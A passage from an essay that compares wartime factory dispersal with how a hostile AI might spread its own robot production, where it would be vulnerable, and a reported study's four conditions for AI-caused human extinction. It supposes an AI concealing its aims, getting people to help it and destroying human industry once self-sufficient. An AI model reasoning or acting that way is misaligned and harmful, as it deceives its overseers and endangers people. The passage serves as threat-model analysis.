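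Delay would then put people at a serious disadvantage. Soviet aircraft deliveries took about nine months to recover from the evacuation. An industry that doubled every year would grow by about two-thirds in that time. A human economy that lost nine months to moving its factories might fall far behind even if it saved them all.

An AI could probably also disperse its own production more efficiently than people can. Splitting an order between plants gave German workers less practice, but an AI could copy a skill learned at one site to all the others. It would also need fewer extra managers.

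A hostile AI would still face some of the problems of dispersal. Robots need power, spare parts and transport, and the limits that Dubber and Lazar describe for physical weapons would apply to robots too. If deliveries between the AI's sites failed, its assembly lines would stop, as German ones did when the railways failed in the winter of 1944–45. People with working weapons and reliable information could attack the transport between sites, and might hold out for a long time if they acted while the robot industry was still small.

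Human factories would be in a much worse position once the AI could manage without them. Scientific American reports that Vermeer's team concluded an AI could cause human extinction only if it met four conditions: it would have to aim at extinction, control the necessary physical systems, get people to help it and conceal what it was doing, and carry on without human support. An AI with its own power stations, chip plants and repair robots would meet the last condition. It could then destroy human industry without harming itself, which would remove the main reason for restraint that protects factories today.
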